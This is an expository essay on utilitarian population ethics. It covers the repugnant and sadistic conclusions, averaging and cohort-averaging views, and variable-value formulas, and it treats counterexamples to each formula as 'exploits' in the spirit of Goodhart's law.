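# How Repairs to Utilitarian Population Ethics Can Be Gamed

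## How a formula scores a population, and what it means to game one

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. These include choices about having children, climate policy and the risk of human extinction. Much of the theoretical work falls under population axiology. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) describes this as the study of when one state of affairs is better than another, where the two may differ in who exists and how many people exist.

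Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and judge the outcome with the larger sum to be better. This implies that a large enough population of barely good lives is better than a smaller population of excellent ones, which many philosophers reject. They have proposed many repairs to the formula that avoid this conclusion. For one repair after another, critics have then found a different population that scores well but looks plainly bad. This resembles what happens when people game a performance target.

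### Welfare and its zero point

Welfare is how good a life is for the person who lives it, summed over the whole life. In this literature, a population is everyone who ever lives in a given outcome, not only the people alive at one date. A population formula is a rule that ranks populations by their members' welfare.

The welfare scale needs a zero point. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, defines a neutral life as one with the same welfare as a life that has no good or bad components. Lives above that level have positive welfare and are worth living; lives below it have negative welfare. A life whose joys and pains exactly cancel is therefore also neutral. Where zero falls depends on what makes a life good. A hedonist, for whom only pleasure and pain matter, would count a life of a few happy days as worth living, while someone who also values knowledge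 or friendship might not. Arrhenius doubts that the puzzles of population ethics depend on the exact position of zero, provided the theory of welfare roughly respects common sense.

When two outcomes contain the same number of people, the position of the zero point on the welfare scale doesn't affect their ranking. If each contains 100 people, adding one unit to everybody's welfare raises both sums by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. The sum and the average also rank such outcomes the same way. When the number of people varies, moving the zero point can change which outcome has the higher sum, and the sum and the average can disagree. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) compares a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Each totals 1,000, though the averages differ. If the zero moves down by one unit, the same lives score 11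 and 6, and the larger world has the higher total, 1,200 to 1,100. If it moves up by one unit instead, the smaller world has the higher total, 900 to 800.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

The total view ranks populations by the sum of welfare. For a population of N people with welfare levels u₁, u₂, and so on up to uₙ, and an average level Q, its formula is

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = N × Q

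Adding a life at welfare level w changes this sum by exactly w, no matter who else exists or how well off they are. Philosophers call this property separability. It makes the formula easy to apply, and it also means that welfare counts the same whether it goes to a new person or an existing one. Creating a person at welfare 100 adds 100 units, while raising an existing person from 1 to 100 adds 99, so creating the new person is slightly better on the total view.

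Take a population A of 10 billion people, all at welfare 100. Its total welfare is 1,000 billion. A population Z whose members are all at welfare 1 has a higher total once it has more than 1,000 billion people. If the lives in Z are worse, Z can still have the higher total, but it needs more people. At welfare 0.01, it needs just over 100,000 billion. In general, if A has n people at welfare h and everyone in Z is at welfare e, Z has the higher total once its population exceeds nh/e, which is finite for any e above zero.

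The repugnant conclusion is that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named it. In Parfit (1986), *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the people in Z, the larger population, never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". Henry Sidgwick came close to the point much earlier, when he wrote that utilitarians should encourage population growth until total happiness, rather than average happiness, is at its highest.

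A principle should be judged by what it implies about impossible cases as well as possible ones. Nobody could bring Z about, since the world's resources would run out long before, but Parfit quickly dismisses this as an objection. He imagines a negative utilitarian, who holds that only the relief of suffering matters, and whose view therefore implies that the painless destruction of all life would be best. The fact that we can't destroy all life doesn't save this view, because it still implies that we ought to regret our inability.

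Parfit does require that we be able to imagine the case. Robert Nozick had objected to utilitarianism with a "utility monster", a single being who gains so much from every resource that, on the utilitarian view, everyone else should be sacrificed to it. Parfit discounts the example because we have no idea what a life millions of times as good as ours would be like. We do know what a drab life is like, and to imagine Z we only have to imagine a great many such lives. Defenders of the repugnant conclusion dispute that this is so easy.

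Non-utilitarians face the problem too. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that it arises for any moral theory in which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

### The mere addition argument

Dropping the total view is not enough to avoid Z, because Parfit found an argument for Z that doesn't require adding up anyone's welfare. It starts from A and goes through an intermediate population, A+. The figures below come from a Pomona College teaching handout (2021), scaled up proportionally to match the populations above.

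| Population | Members | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, 10 billion at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 billion at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, plus a second group whose lives are worth living but less good. Philosophers call this mere addition. Parfit sets the case before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with one group on each side, so that the inequality involves no injustice. He finds it hard to believe that the extra people should never have existed. Their lives are good for them and bad for no one, so A+ is not worse than A.

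Levelling turns A+ into B, which has the same number of people, all at 80. The better-off group loses 20 units per person, and the equally large worse-off group gains 40. Total welfare, average welfare and equality all increase. Parfit argues that anyone who denies that B is better than A+ would have to hold that the condition of the best-off people matters most.

If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. But most people who compare A and B directly think B is worse.

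Repeating the moves leads to a far more uncomfortable result. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a fifth. After 21 rounds the population is Z, with about 21 million billion people at a welfare of roughly 0.92.

Getting from the separate rounds to the verdict that Z is better than A requires full comparability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes. If some pairs of populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, then B might be no worse than A, and the next population, C, no worse than B, while C is still worse than A. Parfit's second argument avoids this assumption. In it, everyone in A+ rises to 105 at the same time as a huge number of extra groups appear at 45. He argues that this change is an outright improvement, since everyone who would have existed anyway gains and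 the better-off shrink to a fraction of one per cent of the population. If every step is an improvement, the argument needs only transitivity, the rule that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* sets out the original paradox as four claims that cannot all be true: the addition principle, the levelling principle, transitivity, and the denial of the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who denies the repugnant conclusion has to give up one of the other three claims, and the main families of repair differ in which one they give up.

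Under most of the repairs, adding people whose lives are worth living can make a population worse. If only the average counts, A+ is worse than A because the average drops from 100 to 70. Formulas that give extra people less weight as the population grows behave like averaging when the population is large, so they also count some additions as worse because they lower the average. Other formulas subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare. With a critical level of 30, adding people at 40 still counts as an improvement, as does adding people at 32 in the next round. Addition first counts as a loss in the third round, when the newcomers are at 25.6. With a penalty for each death, adding a person also counts as a loss if their welfare is less than the penalty.

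A formula that weights people by their rank, and gives the best-off the most weight, can count levelling as a change for the worse. The philosopher Theodore Sider described a formula of this kind, and Arrhenius shows that it ranks some unequal populations above equal ones with more total welfare. Views that place excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones also reject a levelling step, though for a different reason. Parfit tried out the idea that a change is for the worse if the world loses one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, even when the change brings large net benefits. He admitted that the view at times seemed to him "crazy".

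The remaining assumption is that the comparisons can be chained. Some philosophers, among them Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, question transitivity directly. Others also end up with comparisons that can't be chained, because they count only people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared. On that rule, A+ is no worse than A, because the original people are unaffected, and B is better than A+, because the same 20 billion people gain on balance. Both steps hold, but B is still worse than A, because the only people who exist in both fall from 100 to 80.

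### The sadistic conclusion

Several of these repairs imply what Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. A formula implies this conclusion if, for at least one starting population whose members' welfare stays fixed, it ranks adding certain people with negative welfare above adding certain people with positive welfare. The two added groups may differ in size, and the standard examples compare adding a few miserable lives with adding a large number of moderately good ones.

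The total view never implies the sadistic conclusion, because a sum of positive numbers always exceeds a sum of negative ones. So a repair that implies it replaces one bad verdict with another. Sakamoto (2025), in *Dropping Standard Axioms in Population Economics*, observes that it was often difficult in earlier work to avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, and offers a class of rankings that avoids both.

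The name "sadistic conclusion" overstates the fault in some cases. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill point out that a formula can imply the conclusion without treating misery as an improvement. It may rate both additions as bad, whether the lives are miserable or modestly good, and rate adding the good lives as worse only because there are so many of them. The fault is then that the formula scores good lives below zero, which is still strange.

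### Exploits and Goodhart's law

An exploit is a population, or a sequence of choices, that raises a formula's score but seems clearly worse on reflection. Z is an exploit of the total view if one agrees with Parfit that Z is worse. Sequences matter because several changes can each raise the score and together lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the outset.

The word "exploit" suggests Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since extended it to areas such as schools and hospitals. In 2009 New Zealand's government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals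 and found gaming at all of them. Staff "stopped the clock" on patients who were still waiting, or moved them into short-stay units where the target did not apply. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about a tenth should have shown exactly 360, the six-hour limit, but at one hospital 24% did. The target brought real improvements at first, and the gaming grew after those had been achieved.

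The comparison with population formulas is imperfect. Stopping the clock falsifies the record, whereas Z really does contain more welfare than A. Moving patients to another unit is a closer match, because the score is accurate but the purpose isn't served. Even there, though, everyone can state the purpose separately from the score. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on the New Zealand study, notes that a target is rarely a direct expression of its aim. The government set a six-hour target, but its aim was to prevent needlessly long waits. A population formula usually has no separate aim of this kind, because its advocates offer it as the account of what makes one outcome better than another. If the total view is correct, then Z is better than A, and Z's higher score is not a result of gaming.

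Calling Z an exploit therefore assumes that considered judgments about particular populations count as evidence against a formula. Most of the literature assumes this, though people differ over how much weight to give such judgments. *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, an online forum post, recommends that when a theory yields morally wrong outcomes, you "enrich your moral theory rather than twisting your moral judgements". A commenter replied that a snap judgment doesn't automatically override a carefully considered theory, and that you have to work out which is more likely to be wrong.

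Some cases can provide stronger evidence than others, as the post's example shows. It replaces A with 20 billion people in torment at −100 and 3,001 billion people at 1. The torment contributes −2,000 billion and the barely good lives 3,001 billion, for a total of 1,001 billion, so the total view again prefers the result to A's 1,000 billion. Some people who have come to accept Z find this much harder to accept. Greaves suggests that choosing a population axiology comes down to choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up, since impossibility theorems rule out keeping them all.

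Calculating a population's score can thus settle part of an accusation of gaming, but the claim that the population is bad remains open to challenge. For each repair, then, we need to know what it was supposed to fix, which population or series of choices exploits it, and what a defender can say in reply.

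## Averaging welfare across everyone or within each generation

The simplest repair is to divide the total by the number of people. On the average view, one outcome is better than another if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. For a population of N people,

V = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / N = Q

Averaging blocks the repugnant conclusion. Population A, with everyone at 100, scores 100. Population Z, with everyone at 1, scores 1 no matter how many people it has, so it always ranks below A.

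The political philosopher John Rawls gave the average view some support. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, and argued that they would prefer the average view to the total view, because the total view could favour endless population growth however low average welfare fell. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, notes that such growth would be against the choosers' interests as long as they know that they will exist. L. W. Sumner changed features of the choice and derived the total view from the same method. Few philosophers accept the average view today. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, names Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) as one notable exception.

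The trouble starts when the number of people changes. Adding one person at welfare w to N people whose average is Q changes the average by

(N × Q + w) / (N + 1) − Q = (w − Q) / (N + 1)

On the total view, a new person with welfare w adds w to the value of the world. Under averaging, a new life improves the world if its welfare is above the existing average Q, even if it is below zero, and makes the world worse if its welfare is below Q, even if the life is excellent. This effect shrinks as the population size N grows.

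### Exploits of the simple average

Suppose only one person exists, in torment, with a welfare of −100. Now add 99 people at −90. Total welfare falls from −100 to −9,010, but the average rises from −100 to −90.1, so on the average view the world has improved. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar case called "Hell Three", in which everyone has a life much worse than nothing except the sadistic tyrants who make the others suffer. The tyrants truthfully say that if their victims have children, the children will suffer slightly less, so the average view favours having them.

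Defenders of the total view often respond to the repugnant conclusion by saying that nobody can imagine a population as large as Z. That reply does not work here because a hundred people in torment are easy to imagine.

The average view also implies the sadistic conclusion. Start with ten people at 10. Adding one person at −1 brings the average to 99/11, which is 9. Adding 100 people at 5 brings it to 600/110, or about 5.5, so the average view ranks adding the 100 good lives as worse than adding the one bad life. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears point out in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) that even adding two people at 1 is worse than adding the person at −1, because it brings the average to 8.5.

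Parfit thought that anyone drawn to averaging would have to add a principle that more suffering in lives not worth living is always bad, without limit. That would deal with Hell Three, but not with good lives that fall below the average. Suppose that Adam and Eve are the only people who ever live, and that their lives are wonderful. On the average view, a history with a billion billion people who are almost as well off would be worse. Parfit found this hard to believe but not absurd, since it is at least a pity that nobody in the larger history lives quite as well as Adam and Eve. But the average view also implies that it would be worse if the billion billion people lived in addition to Adam and Eve and took nothing from them, and Parfit called that absurd.

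The comparison with Q also makes the value of a birth depend on people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose 10 billion people lived in ancient times and 90 billion have lived since, with the later group averaging 45. A couple expects to have a child whose welfare will be 50. If the ancients averaged 40, the overall average is 44.5 and the child's birth improves the world. If archaeologists discover that the ancients actually averaged 100, the overall average is 50.5 and the same birth makes the world worse. McMahan raised this objection with the Stone Age as his example. Parfit moved it to ancient Egypt, remarking that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether to have children, and it has since been known as the Egyptology objection.

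Both the number of past people and their welfare can matter. McMahan compares creating 100,000 people at welfare level 5 with creating 1,000 people at level 50.

| Other people counted | Average after adding 100,000 at 5 | Average after adding 1,000 at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at 1 | 4.64 | 5.45 |
| 1,010,000 at 1 | 1.36 | 1.05 |

When few other people exist, the average depends mostly on the newcomers' own welfare, so the average view favors the smaller, happier group. When many others exist, the view ranks the groups roughly by the number of newcomers multiplied by how far their welfare is above the existing average, so it favors the larger group. McMahan was considering a practical version of the view, which counts only people whose welfare we know. On that version, finding records of a million forgotten people at welfare 1 would reverse the choice.

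An obvious response is to leave out the dead, and Parfit considers two ways to do it. If only people who live after we act count, we could improve the outcome by killing everyone except the best-off. If everyone now alive counts, along with all future people, killing no longer helps, but the average can still be gamed. In Parfit's "How Only France Survives", a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists produce just enough antidote for France. The French, who were going to be the best-off people in the world for centuries, end up slightly worse off without foreign art, literature and technology. Suppose their welfare falls from 100 to 95, and the billions of people who would have been born elsewhere would have been at 80. The average for those centuries rises from a little over 80 to 95, although nobody gains. Even with the dead left out, whether a couple should have a child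 would still depend on how well people will live thousands of years from now.

The average view can also be exploited when the size of the population is uncertain. A natural way to extend the view to risky choices is to maximise the expected average. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, prove that this can go against the interests of everyone the choice affects. Suppose a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, Ann is the only person who ever lives, and if it lands tails, nine others live too. Everyone has a welfare of 50. An available gamble would give Ann 10 more units on heads and take 20 from her on tails, without affecting the others. Ann's expected welfare would fall by 5. But the average would rise by 10 on heads and fall by only 2 on tails, where Ann is one of ten. The expected average would therefore rise by 4, so maximising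 it means taking the gamble, even though Ann, the only person affected, has reason to refuse it.

### Lifetimes and moments

Critics have often objected that the average view favours killing anyone less happy than average. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, showed that whether it does depends on what one averages. The total view gives the same result whether it adds up happiness across people first or across time first, but the order matters when one takes an average. One procedure sums each person's happiness over their whole life and then averages across everyone who ever lives. Another averages happiness across the people alive at each moment and then sums those averages over time.

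In Hurka's example, nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, but one man enjoys only 900. On the same scale, the happiest person today enjoys 10. For simplicity, suppose there are ten people, all born in the same year, who each live to 80 unless killed.

| | The man lives to 80 | Someone kills him at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the living, in each of the last 40 years | 990 | 1,000 |
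| Average lifetime total | 79,200 | 75,600 |

Killing him removes him from the average of every later moment, so those averages rise. But he still counts in the lifetime average. His lifetime total falls from 72,000 to 36,000 and the divisor is still ten, so the lifetime average falls. McMahan reports that Parfit gives the same reply to the charge. Parfit says the critics assume that only the survivors count, when the average should cover everyone who ever lives.

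Later, in 1983, Hurka offered a different defence, which the blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes. He wrote that a principle for comparing populations was never meant to be the whole of morality, and that other principles forbid killing people to get a better population. This answers the complaint about killing, but the ranking is still a problem. Averaging across the living implies that it would be better for the happy man to die of a heart attack at 40, and no rule against murder makes that easier to accept. Grill states the objection in this form and calls it Early Death.

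Since population ethicists usually measure welfare over whole lives, the standard average view escapes Early Death, but it can favor extinction. Hurka imagines that lives so far have each contained 100,000 units of happiness and that future lives will contain only 90,000 because winter has disappeared. Every future life would lower the lifetime average, so the view implies that it would be best if humanity stopped having children. Averaging across the people alive at each time and summing over time avoids this, because a year full of happy people adds a great deal to the sum and an empty year adds nothing. But summing over time leads to its own repugnant conclusion, that any finite history of great happiness is worse than a long enough history in which people's experiences are barely worth having.

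Hurka also asks why anyone should average across people but add across time. Averaging across both would remove the mismatch, along with the conclusion about long drab histories, but the results are worse. If a person has enjoyed 1,000 units of welfare a year so far and will enjoy 900 a year from now on, his remaining years would lower his lifetime average, so on this view it would be better if he died today.

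### Averaging each birth cohort

Grill's repair keeps lifetime welfare but averages it only among people born at about the same time. Time is divided into periods, for instance years, and each life belongs to the year in which it starts. If aₜ is the average lifetime welfare of the people born in year t, then over T years

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T

A year without births counts as zero. Grill's case for the formula starts from what people seem to hope for. We hope that people born in 2100 will have good lives and that humanity will last, but few of us hope that many people will be born in 2100. The sum of averages fits all three attitudes. It also avoids Hurka's extinction case, because a new generation with an average welfare of 90,000 adds 90,000 to the score however well earlier generations lived. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians no longer affects the value of a birth today.

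Economists were using similar formulas before Grill defended one. Tarsney and colleagues point out that economists who model climate policy and the wider economy often sum the average welfare of each period, largely out of habit and because it makes computation easier. Any fault in the formula could therefore affect policy advice.

Grill dates each life by its birth because every alternative he examines brings back Early Death. Suppose instead that a life counted in every year it lasted. One person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. A second either lives to 80 with a welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with a welfare of 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, for a total score of 5,600. If the second dies early, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, so the score rises to 5,730 even though the second person is worse off.

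Dating lives by when they end works no better. Grill imagines one person who dies in year 1 with a welfare of 10 and another who dies in year 2 with a welfare of 90. If a third person also dies in year 2 with a welfare of 90, the score, which is the sum of each year's average, is 10 + 90 = 100. If he dies a year sooner with a welfare of 80, the first year's average rises to 45 and the score to 135. When lives are dated by birth, an early death cannot move a person to a different year, so it can affect the score only by changing his lifetime welfare.

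Like Hurka's sum over moments, the formula lets duration make up for quality. Five million years with everyone at 1,000 score the same as five billion years with everyone at 1. Grill is inclined to accept this, and thinks people who value humanity's survival may find it easier to accept than the original repugnant conclusion. For those who don't accept it, he suggests giving extra weight to high averages. This raises the number of low-welfare centuries needed to outweigh a period of high welfare. But if there is no limit on how long humanity lasts, enough of those centuries will still outweigh it unless the weighting is more elaborate.

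Tarsney and colleagues doubt that the formula answers the Egyptology objection. They imagine an ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child. The Egyptians of her time lived across an ocean nobody could cross, and their welfare seems no more relevant to her decision than to ours. Yet they belong to her child's birth cohort, so under Grill's formula a happy child could make the world worse because the Egyptians were happier. The same problem arises with aliens too distant to exchange a message with us in a human lifetime.

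Grill agrees that the value of an existing person's welfare cannot depend on how other people are doing, but he thinks the value of a future person's welfare can. If we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that the population of 2207 will be twice what we expected, he does not find it implausible that our gift is worth half as much as we thought. He thinks future lives matter collectively, as the quality of life of a generation, so one more unexceptional life has no value of its own. Tarsney and colleagues recognise the intuition but deny that Grill's formula captures it. On the formula, an extra life has no value only if its welfare exactly matches the average of its cohort. A life slightly above that average improves the world, and one slightly below makes it worse.

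Distant populations raise a second problem. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which faraway events are simultaneous, so there is no single answer to who is born at the same time. For events in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, a person standing still and a passenger on an airliner heading towards it disagree by about two years. That is enough to put a birth there in a different yearly cohort and so change the whole population's score. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that Grill must either let the value of an outcome vary with the observer's speed or declare one frame of reference morally special. Any view that discounts welfare by its date has the same problem.

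### Raising the score by moving births

Since the formula groups people by date of birth, the score can change even when nobody's welfare does. Grill himself gives an example. Suppose 100 people are born in year 1, none in year 2 and 100 in year 3, and everyone's welfare is 100. The score is then 200. If one of the year 1 mothers gives birth a little late, so that her child is born in year 2, the score rises to 300.

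Parents could also time a birth to suit the size of the cohort. A child with welfare of 90 raises that year's average by 0.3 if there are 99 others at 60, but by 3 if there are only nine. Parents who expect an above-average child should therefore aim for a year with few births, and parents who expect a happy but below-average child should aim for a baby boom, when the child will lower the average less. Tarsney and colleagues add that if animals count, a couple might have reason to delay conception until the year's hatch of periodical cicadas is over.

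Their main objection rests on the example below, in which the same three people exist in both outcomes and everyone is worse off in outcome B.

| | Outcome A, period 1 | Outcome A, period 2 | Outcome B, period 1 | Outcome B, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person i | | 11 | | 10 |
| Person j | 21 | | | 20 |
| Person k | 31 | | 30 | |
| Average | 26 | 11 | 30 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | | 45 | |

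In B, person j is born one period later and everyone loses one unit of welfare, yet the score rises from 37 to 45. Person j is the least happy member of the first cohort but the happiest member of the second, so the move raises both cohorts' averages. The move adds 10 to the score, and the loss of welfare subtracts 2. Everyone could lose 4.9 units and the score would still be higher than in A. Statisticians know this effect from a joke by the comedian Will Rogers, that migrants from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states.

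The total view and the average view both avoid this fault. They prefer A, which has a total of 63 against 60 and an average of 21 against 20. Of all the exploits of averaging, this one depends least on disputed intuitions, because everyone is worse off and no one is created, so it doesn't matter whether a drab life is worth creating. Tarsney and colleagues trace the fault to treating cohorts as if they had interests separate from those of their members. They credit Toby Ord with raising the same objection in unpublished work, and John Broome with raising a similar one in 1992.

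A defender could deny that the same person can be born at two different times, so that person j in A and person j in B would be different people. B would then no longer be worse for everyone, but this hardly makes the formula more plausible. It would still imply that having a less happy child later is better than having a happier child earlier, even though both of the other people would be worse off.

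### Whether Grill's restrictions help

Grill does not propose the bare formula as a complete theory. He suggests replacing yearly averages with moving averages, and he applies the formula only to future lives with positive welfare. Tarsney and colleagues say in a footnote that these complications do not affect their objections, and the arithmetic mostly supports this claim.

With a moving average, each year's value is the average lifetime welfare of everyone born within 15 years of it on either side, a window of 31 years. This takes care of the empty year between two full ones, since no year counts as zero unless the whole window around it is empty. It also weakens the three-person case without removing it. Suppose the two birth years in the table are d years apart, with d no more than 31. Then 31 − d windows include both years, and in these the average simply falls by 1, from 21 to 20. Another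 d windows include only the first year and d include only the second, and in each of these the average rises by 4. The score changes by

8d − (31 − d) = 9d − 31

Delaying the birth by three years lowers the score by 4, but delaying it by four years raises it by 5. A shorter delay is enough when the losses are smaller. If everyone loses 0.3 instead of 1, delaying the birth by one year raises the score.

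Restricting the formula to positive lives doesn't change the result in the table, where everyone's welfare is positive, but it does block the first exploit of the simple average. If lives below zero are excluded from the average and counted separately as bad, creating 99 people in torment cannot improve the outcome. Grill leaves open how to count such lives, and says the most pressing remaining task is to develop a theory that combines the different values.

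The obvious way to combine them can lower the score when one person gains and nobody loses. Let the score be the average of the positive lives, minus five times the amount by which each negative life falls below zero. Ten people at 10 and one at −0.1 then score 9.5. If the eleventh person's welfare rises to 0.1, that person is included in the average, and the score falls to 9.1. This method also still implies the sadistic conclusion, because adding the person at −0.1 to the original ten is better than adding 100 people at 5, which gives about 5.5. With a multiplier larger than five, the same problem arises for lives closer to zero. A fixed penalty for each negative life would have to exceed any possible fall in the average, and then a single slightly bad life would outweigh a whole generation of excellent ones.

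Grill has a good reason for leaving existing people out of the formula, which would otherwise favour helping people born in years with few births. One extra unit of welfare for one person raises the average by 0.1 in a cohort of ten, but by only 0.01 in a cohort of 100. But future people become existing people, and each person's welfare then counts in its own right. Before the three people in the table are born, the formula favours outcome B. Once they are all alive, the rule implies that A would have been better. Planners who followed the rule could know in advance that they would later judge their choice a mistake.

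Tarsney and colleagues extend their criticism to every formula that sorts people into groups and adds up the groups' average welfare. Putting everyone in one group gives the average view, and putting each person in a separate group gives the total view. They argue that any sorting in between leads to the sadistic conclusion and a form of the Egyptology objection, as averaging does. If there is no limit on the number of groups, it also leads to the repugnant conclusion, as the total view does. And if a person can belong to different groups in different outcomes, the formula can count a change that hurts everyone as an improvement.

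Better groups within which to compare people's welfare would be hard to find. Relations that might matter morally, such as trading with each other or living under the same government, don't divide humanity into separate groups. A woman may stand in such a relation to her grandmother, and her grandmother to someone in an earlier generation, and a long enough chain of these links leads back to ancient Egypt.

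## Giving extra people less weight as the population grows

The average view ranks Adam and Eve alone above a much larger population of people almost as happy, so it seems to give population size too little weight. The total view seems to give it too much, because it ranks Z above A. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a compromise that works like the total view when few people exist and like the average view when many do.

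Hurka (1983) proposed principles of this kind in *Value and population size*. He started from the idea that population growth seems to matter more when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on existing people. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, describes Hurka's analogy with endangered species, whose last members we go to great lengths to save simply because there are so few of them.

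The formula multiplies average welfare by a function of population size:

V = f(n) × Q

Here n is the number of people who ever live, Q is their average welfare, and f(n) never falls as n rises. If f(n) = n, this is the total view, and if f is constant, it is the average view. Hurka presented his theory as a set of curves on a graph. In 1986 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng spelled out a version that also covers unequal populations, which philosophers now call number-dampened utilitarianism. Ng discussed it again in 1989 under the name Theory X′, after "Theory X", Parfit's name for the theory he hoped someone would find. Hurka's more general version also transforms the average, so that V = f(n) × g(Q).

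### If f has no upper limit

Suppose f(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The second person adds half as much to f as the first, and the hundredth adds a hundredth as much. For ten people f is about 2.93, so ten people at welfare 100 score about 293. A population at welfare 1 scores f(n), so it ranks above those ten people once f(n) passes 293.

The sum grows very slowly but has no limit. It is roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, and it passes 293 when n is about 10^127. On the total view, 1,001 people at welfare 1 are enough for the same verdict. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever face this choice, but the objection still stands, as it does against the total view.

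The slow growth also means that adding people with good lives can lower the score more than adding someone with a bad life. A population of 100 people at welfare 100 scores about 519. Adding one person at −10 lowers the score to 514, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 441. This version of the formula therefore implies the sadistic conclusion as well as the repugnant conclusion.

The repugnant conclusion follows exactly when f is unbounded. A population of n people at welfare h scores f(n) × h, and m people at a lower welfare e score f(m) × e. If f is unbounded, the second score exceeds the first once m is large enough. If f is bounded, it approaches some limit L, and people at welfare e can never score more than L × e. A large enough population at h has f(n) close to L, so it scores more than L × e. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) prove this equivalence for a wider class of formulas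 in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*. They also show that, under a mild condition, the formulas that avoid the repugnant conclusion imply the sadistic conclusion.

### If f has an upper limit

Now let f(n) = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The first person adds 1 to f, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on, and f never reaches 10. Ten people at welfare 100 score about 651, while a population at welfare 1 scores less than 10, however large it is. The formula also works well for Adam and Eve. They score 190 alone at welfare 100, and about 990 with 100 others at welfare 99.

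The protection against large, worse-off populations is weak when the better-off population is small. One person at 100 scores 100, and 23 people at 11 score slightly more. Enough lives at any level above 10 can outweigh that one person, but lives below 10 never can. This threshold rises to about 65 for ten people at 100, and to almost 100 for a hundred people. The weighting still avoids the repugnant conclusion, because that conclusion is a claim about every population of excellent lives and a single exception makes it false.

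Trouble comes once f is close to its limit. A hundred people at 100 score almost exactly 1,000.

| Change to 100 people at 100 | New average | f(n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| Add one person at −10 | 98.9 | 10.0 | 989 |
| Add 100 people at 50 | 75 | 10.0 | 750 |

Doubling the population raises f by less than 0.0003, so the increase in size adds almost nothing, while the newcomers' effect on the average subtracts 250 points. Both additions are losses under the formula, but it ranks creating one miserable person above creating 100 people with good lives. A separate moral rule against creating miserable people, like Hurka's rule against killing, would not change this ranking.

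How good a new life has to be depends on how many people there are. If everyone else is at 100, a new person improves the world only if their welfare is above the following levels:

| People already counted | Total view | f(n) = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 44.1 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 71.3 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 97.4 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 99.97 | 100 |

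The exploits of the average view also return gradually as the population grows. If one person has a welfare of −100, adding 99 people at −90 lowers the score from −100 to about −901, as it should. But if 100 people are at −100, adding another 100 at −90 raises the score from −1,000 to −950.

Hurka knew that his principles sometimes count adding a good life as a loss, and he thought this acceptable. James Hudson disagreed in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987), arguing that the compromise is no improvement on either of the views it combines. Sider reconstructs the argument as a version of the Egyptology objection, about a hermit with a good life who never affects anyone else. Hudson thought the objection defeats every compromise between the total and average views, but Sider showed that a formula weighting people by their rank in welfare avoids it, though he did not endorse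 that formula.

### Choosing how fast the value diminishes

The function f in these examples levels off after a few dozen people, which no defender would propose for the real world. A defender can say that f should level off much later, so that good lives still add value at real population sizes but astronomical numbers of drab lives do not.

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, test this by asking how late f would have to level off. They suggest that the existence of a happy professor in a rich country today surely doesn't make the world worse, provided that nobody else is affected. They then ask the reader to hold on to that judgment while imagining a future so long and prosperous that the professor's welfare is far below average. They need only the conditional claim that the professor's life still wouldn't make the world worse if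 such a future came about, and they don't predict that it will.

Their imagined world contains these people:

| Group | Number of people | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Past people | 120 billion | 1 |
| People with excellent lives by today's standards | 1 billion | 2 |
| Future people | 1 trillion | 10 |

Average welfare is about 9. The function is f(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α), where a larger α makes f level off at a larger population. Adding the professor, at welfare 2, slightly raises f and lowers the average. For the gain to offset the loss, α must be at least about 2.3 trillion.

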